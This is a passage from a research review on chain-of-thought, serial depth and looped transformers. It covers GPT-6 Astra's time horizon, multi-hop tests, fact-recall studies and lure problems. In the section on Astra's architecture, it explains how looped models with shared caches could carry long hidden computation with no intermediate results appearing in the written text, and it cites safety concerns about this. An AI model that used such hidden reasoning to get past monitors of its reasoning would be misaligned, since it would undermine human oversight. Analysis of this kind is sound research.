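Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon for direct answers had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

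Human time is a rough measure of serial depth because a person may spend three minutes on work that a network can do in parallel. Some questions also test memory, and Ward and colleagues had to rely on another model's estimates of human time for many benchmarks. As a check, they counted the fewest tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's direct answers replaced about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning, and the figure for the best models doubled every 437 days.

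Progress is faster when models can write out their reasoning. On software tasks, their horizons have doubled about every 182 days. The trends with and without written reasoning separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. This fits the serial-computation account, because the depth of one pass changed little in those years while developers trained models to write much longer chains.

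GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, exceeded the slower trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Ward and colleagues had expected the best models to reach about 7 minutes by 2028. The table compares some of the two models' direct answers.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
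| Visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder visual patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The test conditions differed slightly. Astra received a stronger instruction to answer at once and had one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 had eight. Astra produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

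The horizon is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Those scores show that the model can do tasks of that length, but not where it would begin to fail. The curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone is nearly flat, with b at about 0.28. Success falls from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on 2.5-hour tasks, so a small change in the scores moves the 50% point a long way. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the horizon ranged from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

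The researchers dealt with this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, it would be 43 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. One critic objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed failures. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as KenKen, so success on tasks of many hours would be surprising.

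The UK AI Security Institute's figure for mathematics alone was 30 minutes. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 is much more certain than any of these figures.

### Questions with several hops

A multi-hop question is one in which each fact tells the model which fact to look up next. This makes it a more direct test of serial depth than human time. In one informal test, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to name a chemical element with no reasoning beforehand. The longest version of the question goes through these steps:

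1. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The national capital farthest down the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's international airport has the name of the inventor Nikola Tesla.
5. "Tesla" has five letters, and element number 5 is boron.

Shorter versions start further along the chain.

| The question begins with | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
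|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Both models do worse as the chain gets longer, as expected if each hop uses some of the available depth. Astra can follow two or three more hops than Sol before it starts to fail. Its four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version may be no better than guesses, since most surnames have between four and eight letters. A model might also get from "Belgrade" and "inventor" to Tesla without following each hop.

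Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions in the test, and on some it was right in every attempt while Sol was right in none. One of these questions, which each model attempted 20 times, was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake (rice, so Richard Feynman).

A person who knew the facts could answer the Einstein question in under two minutes. Astra usually fails it, yet when answering directly, it solves many competition problems that take people much longer. This is further evidence that the time a person needs to solve a problem is not the same as the problem's serial depth.

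### Why did Astra improve so much?

Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, with a design similar to that of Geiping and colleagues. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, and Pachocki promised more details later.

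The report and the statement are compatible, because a 32-layer network that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary 64-layer one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops of a fairly shallow network. It is unclear how a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can do so much more in a direct answer.

A limited increase in depth, such as a factor of two, could explain more of the jump than Pachocki's statement might suggest. The same essay reports, from experiments with open models, that the time horizon for direct answers doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, twice the layers would mean about six times the horizon, which would raise GPT-5.5's from three minutes to 19. This matches the estimate for Astra, but that may well be a coincidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep GPT-5.5 is, the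 essay warns that the experiments had several confounders, and repeated layers may help less than new ones.

People have proposed several other explanations, and most remain conjectures.

Looping gives a model repeated chances to retrieve facts. An ordinary transformer stores a fact in the weights of particular layers. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", it first has to identify John Lennon and then look up his wife. If the fact about his wife is stored only in early layers, the model may identify Lennon after those layers have already run. A looped model passes the vectors through those layers again on the next loop, when it can use the fact.

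Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with invented facts. They trained models from scratch on 40,000 facts linking 2,000 entities, along with many two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop questions, so the models learned those facts but never had to combine them. They then tested the models on new questions that each combined two of those facts. An ordinary eight-layer model never learned to answer them, however long it trained, but a looped model that ran four layers twice, for the same depth, did.

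Kohli and colleagues then used the logit lens to see where the models failed. The ordinary model could find the middle entity, the equivalent of Lennon, but could not take the second step. Training had not required it to store the facts for that step in its later layers too.

This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it shows that looping can help at the same depth. It also fits Astra's results on multi-hop questions. But the models were tiny and were trained only on artificial data, and it isn't certain that Astra has loops. Large ordinary models may also store common facts in several places, which would reduce the advantage of looping.

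A written token carries at most about 17 bits to the next pass, while a loop passes on whole vectors. This could explain why a loop helps more than a written token, but not why Astra gives better direct answers than Sol, because the layers of an ordinary network also pass whole vectors to one another.

Another informal test gave OpenAI's models lists of calculations such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b", and asked for the final value of one variable without any written reasoning. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Some of this performance came from guessing with statistical shortcuts. For example, when a list includes division with rounding, many different starting values lead to the same result, so the model doesn't need to follow every step.

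New versions of the test ruled out the most obvious shortcuts by using only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bit operation called XOR. All the models did worse, but Astra could still handle lists about three times as long as any other model could, so shortcuts explain at most a small part of its lead. Astra may not need many more layers than the other models to achieve this lead on the swaps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's small models, doubling the length of a list of rotations took about five extra layers, so tripling it would take about eight.

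Astra might have seen the test problems, or very similar ones, during training, which could have raised its scores on competition mathematics. Such contamination is unlikely to explain its scores on the multi-hop questions, many of which were newly invented, or on the randomly generated calculations.

**General capability.** OpenAI reportedly attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent overall, not to looping. Critics reply that this explains nothing unless it identifies what lets the model take more hidden steps. Each step may have become more reliable. If a model gets each of five independent hops right 60% of the time, it answers the whole question correctly about 8% of the time. At 95% per hop, that rises to 77%. Better training could therefore raise multi-hop scores sharply without adding depth, as long as the network already had more depth than earlier models could use.

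The most radical suggestion is that Astra's depth isn't limited to a single token. In a looped model, each loop normally stores its own keys and values in a cache. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could save memory by reusing cache space. If the cache has room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites the first loop's entries, the 18th overwrites the second's, and so on. This did not lower Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark.

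It does change how results can pass between tokens. Suppose every token goes through 32 loops. The first loop on a new token reads what the model stored during the 17th loop on earlier tokens. The result can then go through another 16 loops before it passes to the first loop on the next token. Each generated token can therefore add 16 loops, or 64 layers in Huginn, to a single chain of dependent steps. After 100 tokens, the chain could be 6,400 layers long without any intermediate result appearing in the text. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which opens a similar path.

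In a model like this, a limit on loops per token would not limit the depth of a whole reply. Pachocki did not specify whether OpenAI counts depth per token or over a reply. But there is no direct evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way, and the idea does not explain its direct answers very well. Programs normally process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so every token is on the same loop and results from later loops are not yet available to any of them. The extra depth builds up only when the model generates tokens one after another, so there was little room for it in the multi-hop test, where the answer was a single word.

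The most plausible explanation is better use of the available depth, through looping, training or both. The calculation tests covered only OpenAI's models. The tester also tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's service blocked the requests.

### Does each token still get one shallow pass?

The serial-computation account usually assumes that every token gets one pass of fixed, limited depth. That assumption doesn't hold for looped models, which can run a token through the same weights repeatedly. The number of passes is adjustable, and a program can even vary it from one token to the next. In these models, writing more tokens is only one of several ways to add serial depth.

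A weaker form of the mathematical limit still applies to looped models. With a fixed number of loops and separate caches, a pass has constant depth, so the TC⁰ bound holds. To handle A5 lists of every length, a model presumably needs text, another kind of feedback, or a number of loops that grows with the input. Kohli and colleagues found that extra loops let their models answer questions with more hops than any in training, but that too many loops made the answers worse. In practice, training may therefore limit the useful depth before the architecture does.

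"Shallow" is the weakest part of the premise. Astra can follow ten lookups without an error in a single pass, which isn't shallow in any ordinary sense. The argument for the serial-computation account requires only that the depth is limited and that hard problems exceed the limit.

The serial-computation account and the virtual-system reading, on which System 2 is the repeated use of System 1's machinery, both predicted that more depth inside the network could replace some written steps. The experiments with addition, school mathematics and invented facts support both accounts, though neither predicted how large Astra's improvement would be. The separate-mechanism reading implies that more depth should not be enough without special machinery for deliberation, but repeating the same few layers often was enough.

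Astra's results are also a problem for definitions of System 2 that depend on visible steps, such as the one in the survey by Ji and colleagues. By that definition, Astra uses System 1 when it solves a competition problem without writing out steps, while a weaker model that writes out two lines of arithmetic uses System 2.

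## Does added depth explain all of the benefit?

A model can gain from written steps even when its network is deep enough to solve the problem in one pass. For example, it may never have learned the one-pass solution, or it may have stored a fact that it cannot recall without a cue in the text. Such explanations do not require a second system, but they attribute some of the benefit to something other than added depth.

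### Which tasks gain from chain-of-thought?

The serial-computation account predicts the largest gains on tasks with many dependent steps, and the early evidence fits this well. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

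The researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This criterion is crude, since it partly selects questions that the model answered by calculating, but it shows that the other questions gained little.

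Sprague and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. Models first wrote a plan for each problem, as a short program for mathematics or a set of formulas for logic, and then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing. On many tasks the plan alone gave less than half of the gain, so most of it came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results. This supports the serial-computation account, because a plan specifies the steps without supplying their results. MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several lookups in a row, fits this account less well, because chain-of-thought gave no overall improvement on it. A few lookups may fit into one pass through the model.

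*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) found a similar pattern in two small open models tested on 25 tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: direct / chain | Qwen 2.5 7B: direct / chain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with several steps | 0 / 66 | 2 / 89 |
| Tracking seven objects that people swap | 16 / 45 | 13 / 74 |
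| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 58 / 84 | 72 / 95 |
| Working out the order of seven objects | 30 / 42 | 50 / 52 |
| Judging what caused an event | 53 / 59 | 56 / 55 |
| Recommending a film | 63 / 53 | 66 / 60 |

Tracking the swapped objects is the same kind of problem as tracking the ball under five cups, and direct answers are hardly better than guesses. Choosing a film that resembles four others has no steps that build on one another. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that on such tasks the chain of thought adds no computation and may lead the model away from a good first answer.

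With reasoning models, the gains have spread to more kinds of task. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), the research group Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The gains were still much larger in mathematics and programming than in creative writing or guessing a photograph's location. Epoch AI suggests one reason unrelated to depth, which is that mathematical answers are easy to check and therefore easier to train models on.

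*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. One large model answered the same prompts with reasoning on and off, and smaller models were then trained on one set of replies or the other. In models with 14 billion parameters, training on the reasoning raised scores in open-ended mathematics from 53.6 to 74.7, and on open-ended general tasks, such as reading comprehension, from 66.1 to 74.2. But the reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary replies. With the same amount of computation, a larger model trained on ordinary replies usually did as well or better, except on open-ended tasks with models of 7 billion parameters or more. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation of any kind, serial or not.

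Results from 2026 are mixed. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* examines forecasting, which has no fixed procedure. It found that the share of the variation Claude Opus 5.5 could predict rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. GPT-6 Astra's share rose from 0.28 to 0.38, while two weaker models gained almost nothing. On questions about what characters in stories believe, Gong and colleagues found reasoning models ahead on one benchmark and behind on another.

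Not all symbolic tasks benefit from reasoning either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. On four of these tasks, Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with reasoning on and off, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with it off when the prompt contained one worked example. Scores on the four tasks were already close to the maximum, leaving little room for improvement. But a model can often process separate characters in parallel, in which case the serial-computation account would also predict no benefit. On that account, the benefit depends on how many steps rely on one another, and some symbolic tasks have few such steps.

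### Learning short steps and long ones

A network may have enough layers for a computation but never learn it in training. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace this to how training text is organized. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France rarely mentions the climate of Paris. A model asked to describe the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it first writes "Paris", because its training data connected France to Paris and Paris to its climate.

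A small example shows how this works with probabilities. Let A, B and C be statements that are each true or false, where A affects C only through B. Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true but only 10% of the time when B is false. Then:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) · P(B | A) + P(C | not B) · P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that has often seen A with B, and B with C, can learn every number on the right. If it has never seen A with C, it has no direct evidence for 0.73 and tends to fall back on how often C is true in general. B is true half of the time overall, so that frequency is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the model instead writes down a value for B before it predicts C, it writes "true" nine times out of ten and gives C a probability of 0.8. Otherwise it gives 0.1. The average over many such chains is the correct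 0.73.

Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables linked at random, and trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million samples from each. Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of linked variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models had to estimate the probability of one member of such a pair from the value of the other. They did much better when they first wrote values for variables in between, even if they had to choose those variables themselves. Writing irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage disappeared when each training sample showed nearly all the variables.

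The models had enough depth to answer directly, since their direct estimates were almost perfect for other pairs that were not directly linked but appeared together in training. The written steps helped only because the relevant pairs never appeared together in the training data. The steps also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on neighbourhood samples gave accurate estimates with written steps after about 120 million tokens, whereas a model trained on complete samples, which included the relevant pairs, needed over three times as much training to do equally well directly.

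The saving can be far greater for longer computations, such as parity. Suppose each input has 30 random bits, and the answer depends on whether ten of them contain an odd number of 1s. The model has to find those ten bits among about 30 million possible choices. A choice with nine right and one wrong predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so a method that improves its guesses gradually gets no signal that it is close. If the training data also give the running parity after each of the ten bits, the model can find the bits one at a time, with at most 30 candidates to try at each step, or 300 in all. In principle, a few dozen examples would be enough to identify the ten bits even without the steps, so the steps mainly make the search easier. Training can also miss a one-pass solution in practice. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models without a chain were right only a quarter of the time on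 A4 × Z5, although a shallow circuit can solve it.

An experimenter can separate learning from depth by keeping the question and the network fixed and changing the training data. If direct answers become accurate once the data cover the question, the network was already deep enough. But the two explanations overlap. Writing may help for the same reason as the loops in Kohli and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, since both let a model apply something it has learned to a result it has just produced. When "Paris" enters the first layer as a token, the model can use whatever it has learned about Paris. This is still serial computation by one mechanism, so the learning argument completes the serial-computation account and does not support the separate-mechanism reading. A supporter of the virtual-system reading could also accept it.

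Another experiment might seem to show that models already have the answer before they write anything. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied vectors from a model's chain-of-thought into a late layer of a run in which it had to answer directly. Some of these vectors led to the correct answer and others did not. For each question, the researchers averaged the successful vectors (c⁺) and the unsuccessful ones (c⁻) and combined them:

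d = c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

They then turned the model's last vector before a direct answer to point in the direction of d. Average accuracy on the 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with chain-of-thought. The replies averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth of the usual length.

But each direction came from a chain the model had already written for the same question, and the researchers used the correct answer to decide which vectors were successful. Neither averaging the directions across a whole task nor trying to predict one from the question alone gave any improvement. The result suggests that much of an ordinary chain is unnecessary once something has set the model on the right course, but it does not show that the models could have found the answers in one pass. On school mathematics the models still wrote out their calculations, in 39 and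 52 tokens instead of 179 and 248.

### Remembering facts

Recalling a single fact should need very little serial depth, yet reasoning helps here too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. For instance, a model may have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to say which famous band first played there. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models did not know without it.

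Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by turning reasoning on and off in the same models. In one experiment they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, close to the 27.9% and 56.9% the model reached with real reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, so the benefit did not come only from switching the reasoning mode on.

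A phrase fixed in advance adds parallel computation but no depth, so Gekhman and colleagues can't be right that its extra tokens get around the depth limit of a single pass. On these questions, a good part of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from parallel computation.

Over many attempts per question, though, the repeated phrase never matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning matters as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a prompt with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it first gave a wrong name. It answered correctly when the prompt listed facts from its reasoning about the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt contained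 meaningless text instead.

Since the two prompts were about equally long, the difference in their results must come mainly from what the facts said, not from extra depth or width when the model answered. In ordinary use, however, the model has to write the facts first, and one may lead to the next. Shuffling the facts would help show whether they work as separate reminders or as steps in a chain. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that questions with several steps benefited more than simple ones. This is some evidence that the facts work as reminders, but fewer than a tenth of the questions had several steps.

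Recalling a false fact in the chain of thought can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question.

This mechanism does little to support the idea that chain-of-thought is deliberation. Gekhman and colleagues compare it to the way one concept brings related ones to mind in people, which psychologists usually classify as System 1. If the comparison holds, the written text gives an associative process better cues, which fits the virtual-system reading but requires no separate machinery. Models may also have to learn to use text this way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recall facts better when prompted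 to think step by step, although they need no such prompt for mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall further.

### Trying more than once

A long chain can contain several attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three will be right 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of the time. But the model also has to recognize the right one, because picking one of the three at random would still succeed only 40% of the time.

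Independent attempts at a question don't need extra depth, because a model could make them in parallel. A fair test therefore compares chain-of-thought with several direct answers to the same question. Sprague and colleagues point out that comparing it with a single direct answer gives chain-of-thought more computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question with reasoning on and off, and measured how often at least one was right. This proportion was higher with reasoning at every number of samples, and in some cases nearly double. So on factual questions, reasoning does more than provide extra attempts. A similar test on mathematics, where the gain from reasoning is much larger, would show how much of that gain comes from repeated attempts.

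An attempt, a check and a correction must happen in sequence, even if each is easy, because the check needs the result of the attempt and the correction needs the result of the check. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from failures 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary models on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, but that ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. Boizard and colleagues found that chains leading to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those leading to right ones, partly because small models explored dead ends or restated the problem.

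Of these mechanisms, checking comes closest to Kahneman's System 2, which endorses or replaces what System 1 suggests. The same network can check an earlier answer in later passes, which fits the virtual-system reading. The separate-mechanism reading would need further evidence, such as signs that training had created a controller that determines when to check and when to go back.

### What does "extends computational depth" mean?

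"Added depth" can mean that written results let later passes build on earlier ones, or that chain-of-thought helps because one pass has too few layers. The first claim applies to long A5 lists, the question about the climate of France's capital, and the correction of a mistake. The second is true of A5 lists that are long enough, but false of the ten-layer models tested by Prystawski and colleagues. It also poorly explains why reasoning helps a model remember a single fact. Neither claim explains the benefit from repeating "Let me think."

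The fourth step of the serial-computation argument, which attributes the gain to added depth, is therefore too strong as a general claim. A safer claim is that models gain mainly by using results they have written down, and that a shortage of layers is only one reason they need to. If so, the tasks that benefit should change with training. A model trained enough on direct answers should stop needing written steps for short problems, but no amount of training will remove the need on arbitrarily long A5 lists, assuming TC⁰ differs from NC¹. This weaker claim also makes it harder to find evidence for a second system, because a gain on a task with few dependent steps could come from better recall or extra width.

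## Does written reasoning correct a wrong first answer?

In Kahneman and Frederick's account, System 2 can replace the answer System 1 suggests. If chain-of-thought works like System 2, a model should sometimes lean towards a wrong answer at first and reject it while writing. The best test is a problem that takes very few steps and has a lure, which is a wrong answer that comes to mind easily.

### The arithmetic of a lure

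In the bat and ball problem, if the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 1.10, so:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

Ten cents is wrong because if the ball cost that much, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is tempting because subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 gives ten cents.

This is one of three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick published in 2005. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives a general formula for the lure and the correct answer in each:

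| Problem | Lure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two items cost T together, and one costs D more than the other. What does the cheaper one cost? | T − D | (T − D) / 2 |
| M machines make M widgets in t minutes. How many minutes do N machines need for N widgets? | N | t |
| A patch of lilies doubles every day and covers the lake on day k. On which day did it cover half? | k / 2 | k − 1 |

The correct answer never takes more than one operation beyond the lure (the intuitive wrong answer), so a model that has learned to do such sums shouldn't need a chain of thought for the extra serial computation. If deliberation has to suppress an intuition, the model should often give the lure when it answers directly and stop doing so when it reasons in writing first.

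However, fewer lure answers would not be enough to show that a model suppresses them. A model that starts by writing an equation may arrive at five cents without ever having favoured ten, so one also has to find out whether the lure came first. Even in people, it doesn't always come first, and many of those who solve the problems start with the correct answer. Others reflect and still get it wrong.

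*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes the bat and ball problem in a way that fits the virtual-system reading. The correct answer, five cents, comes from a longer chain of thought than the intuitive answer, ten cents, and someone may have both in mind before settling on one. On this view, writing or thinking out the longer chain is a learned habit rather than the work of a separate System 2.

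### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4

The best-known experiment with such problems is now mainly of historical interest. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 50 new versions of each of the three problems to ten generations of OpenAI models and about 450 people. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting, often because they failed to understand the question. Tempting wrong answers became common as the models grew, then nearly disappeared with ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of each type of answer.

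| | Correct | Lure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer as briefly as possible | 88 | 10 | 2 |

Written deliberation accounts for only a small part of ChatGPT-4's success. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out their reasoning without being told to, but when Hagendorff and colleagues stopped them from doing so, ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. The written steps did help ChatGPT-4 avoid some tempting wrong answers, which rose from zero to 10% of its responses without them.

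Writing helped the older GPT-3 more. Telling it to use algebra lowered the share of lures by 51 percentage points but raised the share of correct answers by only 23, because other mistakes became much more common. This could reflect a System 2 that suppresses intuitions but is bad at algebra, or a calculation that was different from the start. In one printed reply, about a colony of bats that doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, ChatGPT-3.5 sets up an equation for exponential growth and derives 59 days without ever mentioning the tempting answer of 30.

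GPT-3 could also learn to avoid the lures without writing steps. With two solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the widget problems rose from 2% to 92%. Accuracy rose from 12% to 92% on the lily problems with seven examples, and from zero to about 78% on the bat and ball problems with 30. The weights stayed the same, so the network must have been deep enough to produce the correct answers directly.

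Hagendorff and colleagues repeated the test with 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 accepted the assumption in 72% of cases, not counting those where it lacked the relevant fact. ChatGPT-4 noticed the mistake in 88%, without any chain-of-thought. The researchers say the newer models have "well-developed intuitions". The improvement came mostly from better direct answers rather than from a second stage that corrected them.

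### When the model already knows the trick

The original bat and ball problem is so famous that a model may have memorized the answer. If it has, a correct direct answer doesn't show whether the model avoided the intuitive wrong answer, and written reasoning has no error to correct. This contamination makes written reasoning look less useful than it might be on an unfamiliar problem.

New wording only partly solves this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* uses 600 versions with varying numbers and discards any in which the lure is correct. A model can't have memorized all those answers, but it could have learned to subtract and then halve, which solves every version of the first problem. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training probably included enough similar tasks for it to learn such a method. They think this is less likely to explain its performance on the questions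 with false assumptions, which have no common formula.

Control questions can rule out another shortcut, which is to distrust every obvious answer. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) turns the 150 problems into multiple-choice questions and adds a version of each in which the obvious answer is correct. A model relying on that shortcut would fail those versions. When the obvious answer was wrong, the system tested, Jev, chose the correct option 99% of the time. But checking each listed option against the question is easier than finding the answer, and the problems had been public for years by 2026.

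Results differ for lures that don't follow a formula. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of policies, including cases where the effect was the opposite of what most people would expect. In one case, more parents collected their children late after a day-care centre started fining them for it. Accuracy on this case was only 39%, although the experiment is among the most cited in behavioural economics. Across all the cases, how well known a finding was made no significant difference to accuracy. Chain-of-thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 at baseline, but by only about 5 when the effect was counter-intuitive.

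This result fits neither account well. If written reasoning worked mainly by suppressing intuitions, it should help most where intuition is wrong, but here it helped less. Yet it still multiplied the odds by five, which is a large gain for questions that don't seem to require many dependent steps. Reminders of relevant facts, which explain part of the gain on factual questions, might also explain this one. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* suggests that the intuition behind the errors also shapes the first step of the chain, and that later steps only partly overcome it.

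Reasoning can even lead a model to the tempting wrong answer. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models answered two newer versions of the reflection test while imitating particular people. On one version, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer to 25.5% of the questions, compared with 41.1% for real people. Turning off reasoning removed most of these errors in both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The most natural explanation is that the models used their reasoning to work out what mistake the person would make. If so, the errors result from the imitation task and reveal little about the models' own intuitions, but they do show that a tempting wrong answer is not a reliable sign that a model failed to deliberate.

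### A change of mind between layers

*Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) quotes Kosinski as saying that language models "do not have internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word. Ordinary transformers have no loops, but they compute each word through dozens of layers, and the leading answer may change from one layer to the next.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Franke looked for such changes in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, using Hagendorff and colleagues' problems. Before the problems, they added statements meant to encourage careful or careless answers, such as descriptions of a person's character or of physical or social circumstances. The statements shifted the models' preferences between the correct answer and the lure, even though the models wrote no reasoning. Using the logit lens, they also found that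 early layers tended to favour the lure even when the model ended up correct. They call the evidence suggestive.

A larger study followed. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. At each layer ℓ they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct answer at layer ℓ) − log p(lure at layer ℓ)

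A negative value means that the lure is ahead. If m is the lowest value at any layer and L is the last layer, their measure of a change of mind is:

change of mind = min(0, Δ(L)) − m if m is negative, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a four-layer network has Δ values of −0.5, −2, −0.3 and 1.5. The lure is furthest ahead at the second layer, where m = −2, and the correct answer is ahead at the last, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. A second measure is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, here the fourth.

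The questions included the capital of Illinois, where Chicago is a lure competing with the correct answer, Springfield, and whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. On both kinds of question, models showed larger shifts between answers and settled on one later when there was a lure. The pattern also depended on model size. On the capitals questions, the small GPT-2 favoured the lure throughout, while the largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the correct answer throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a model between them in size, favoured the lure at first and then switched to the correct answer.

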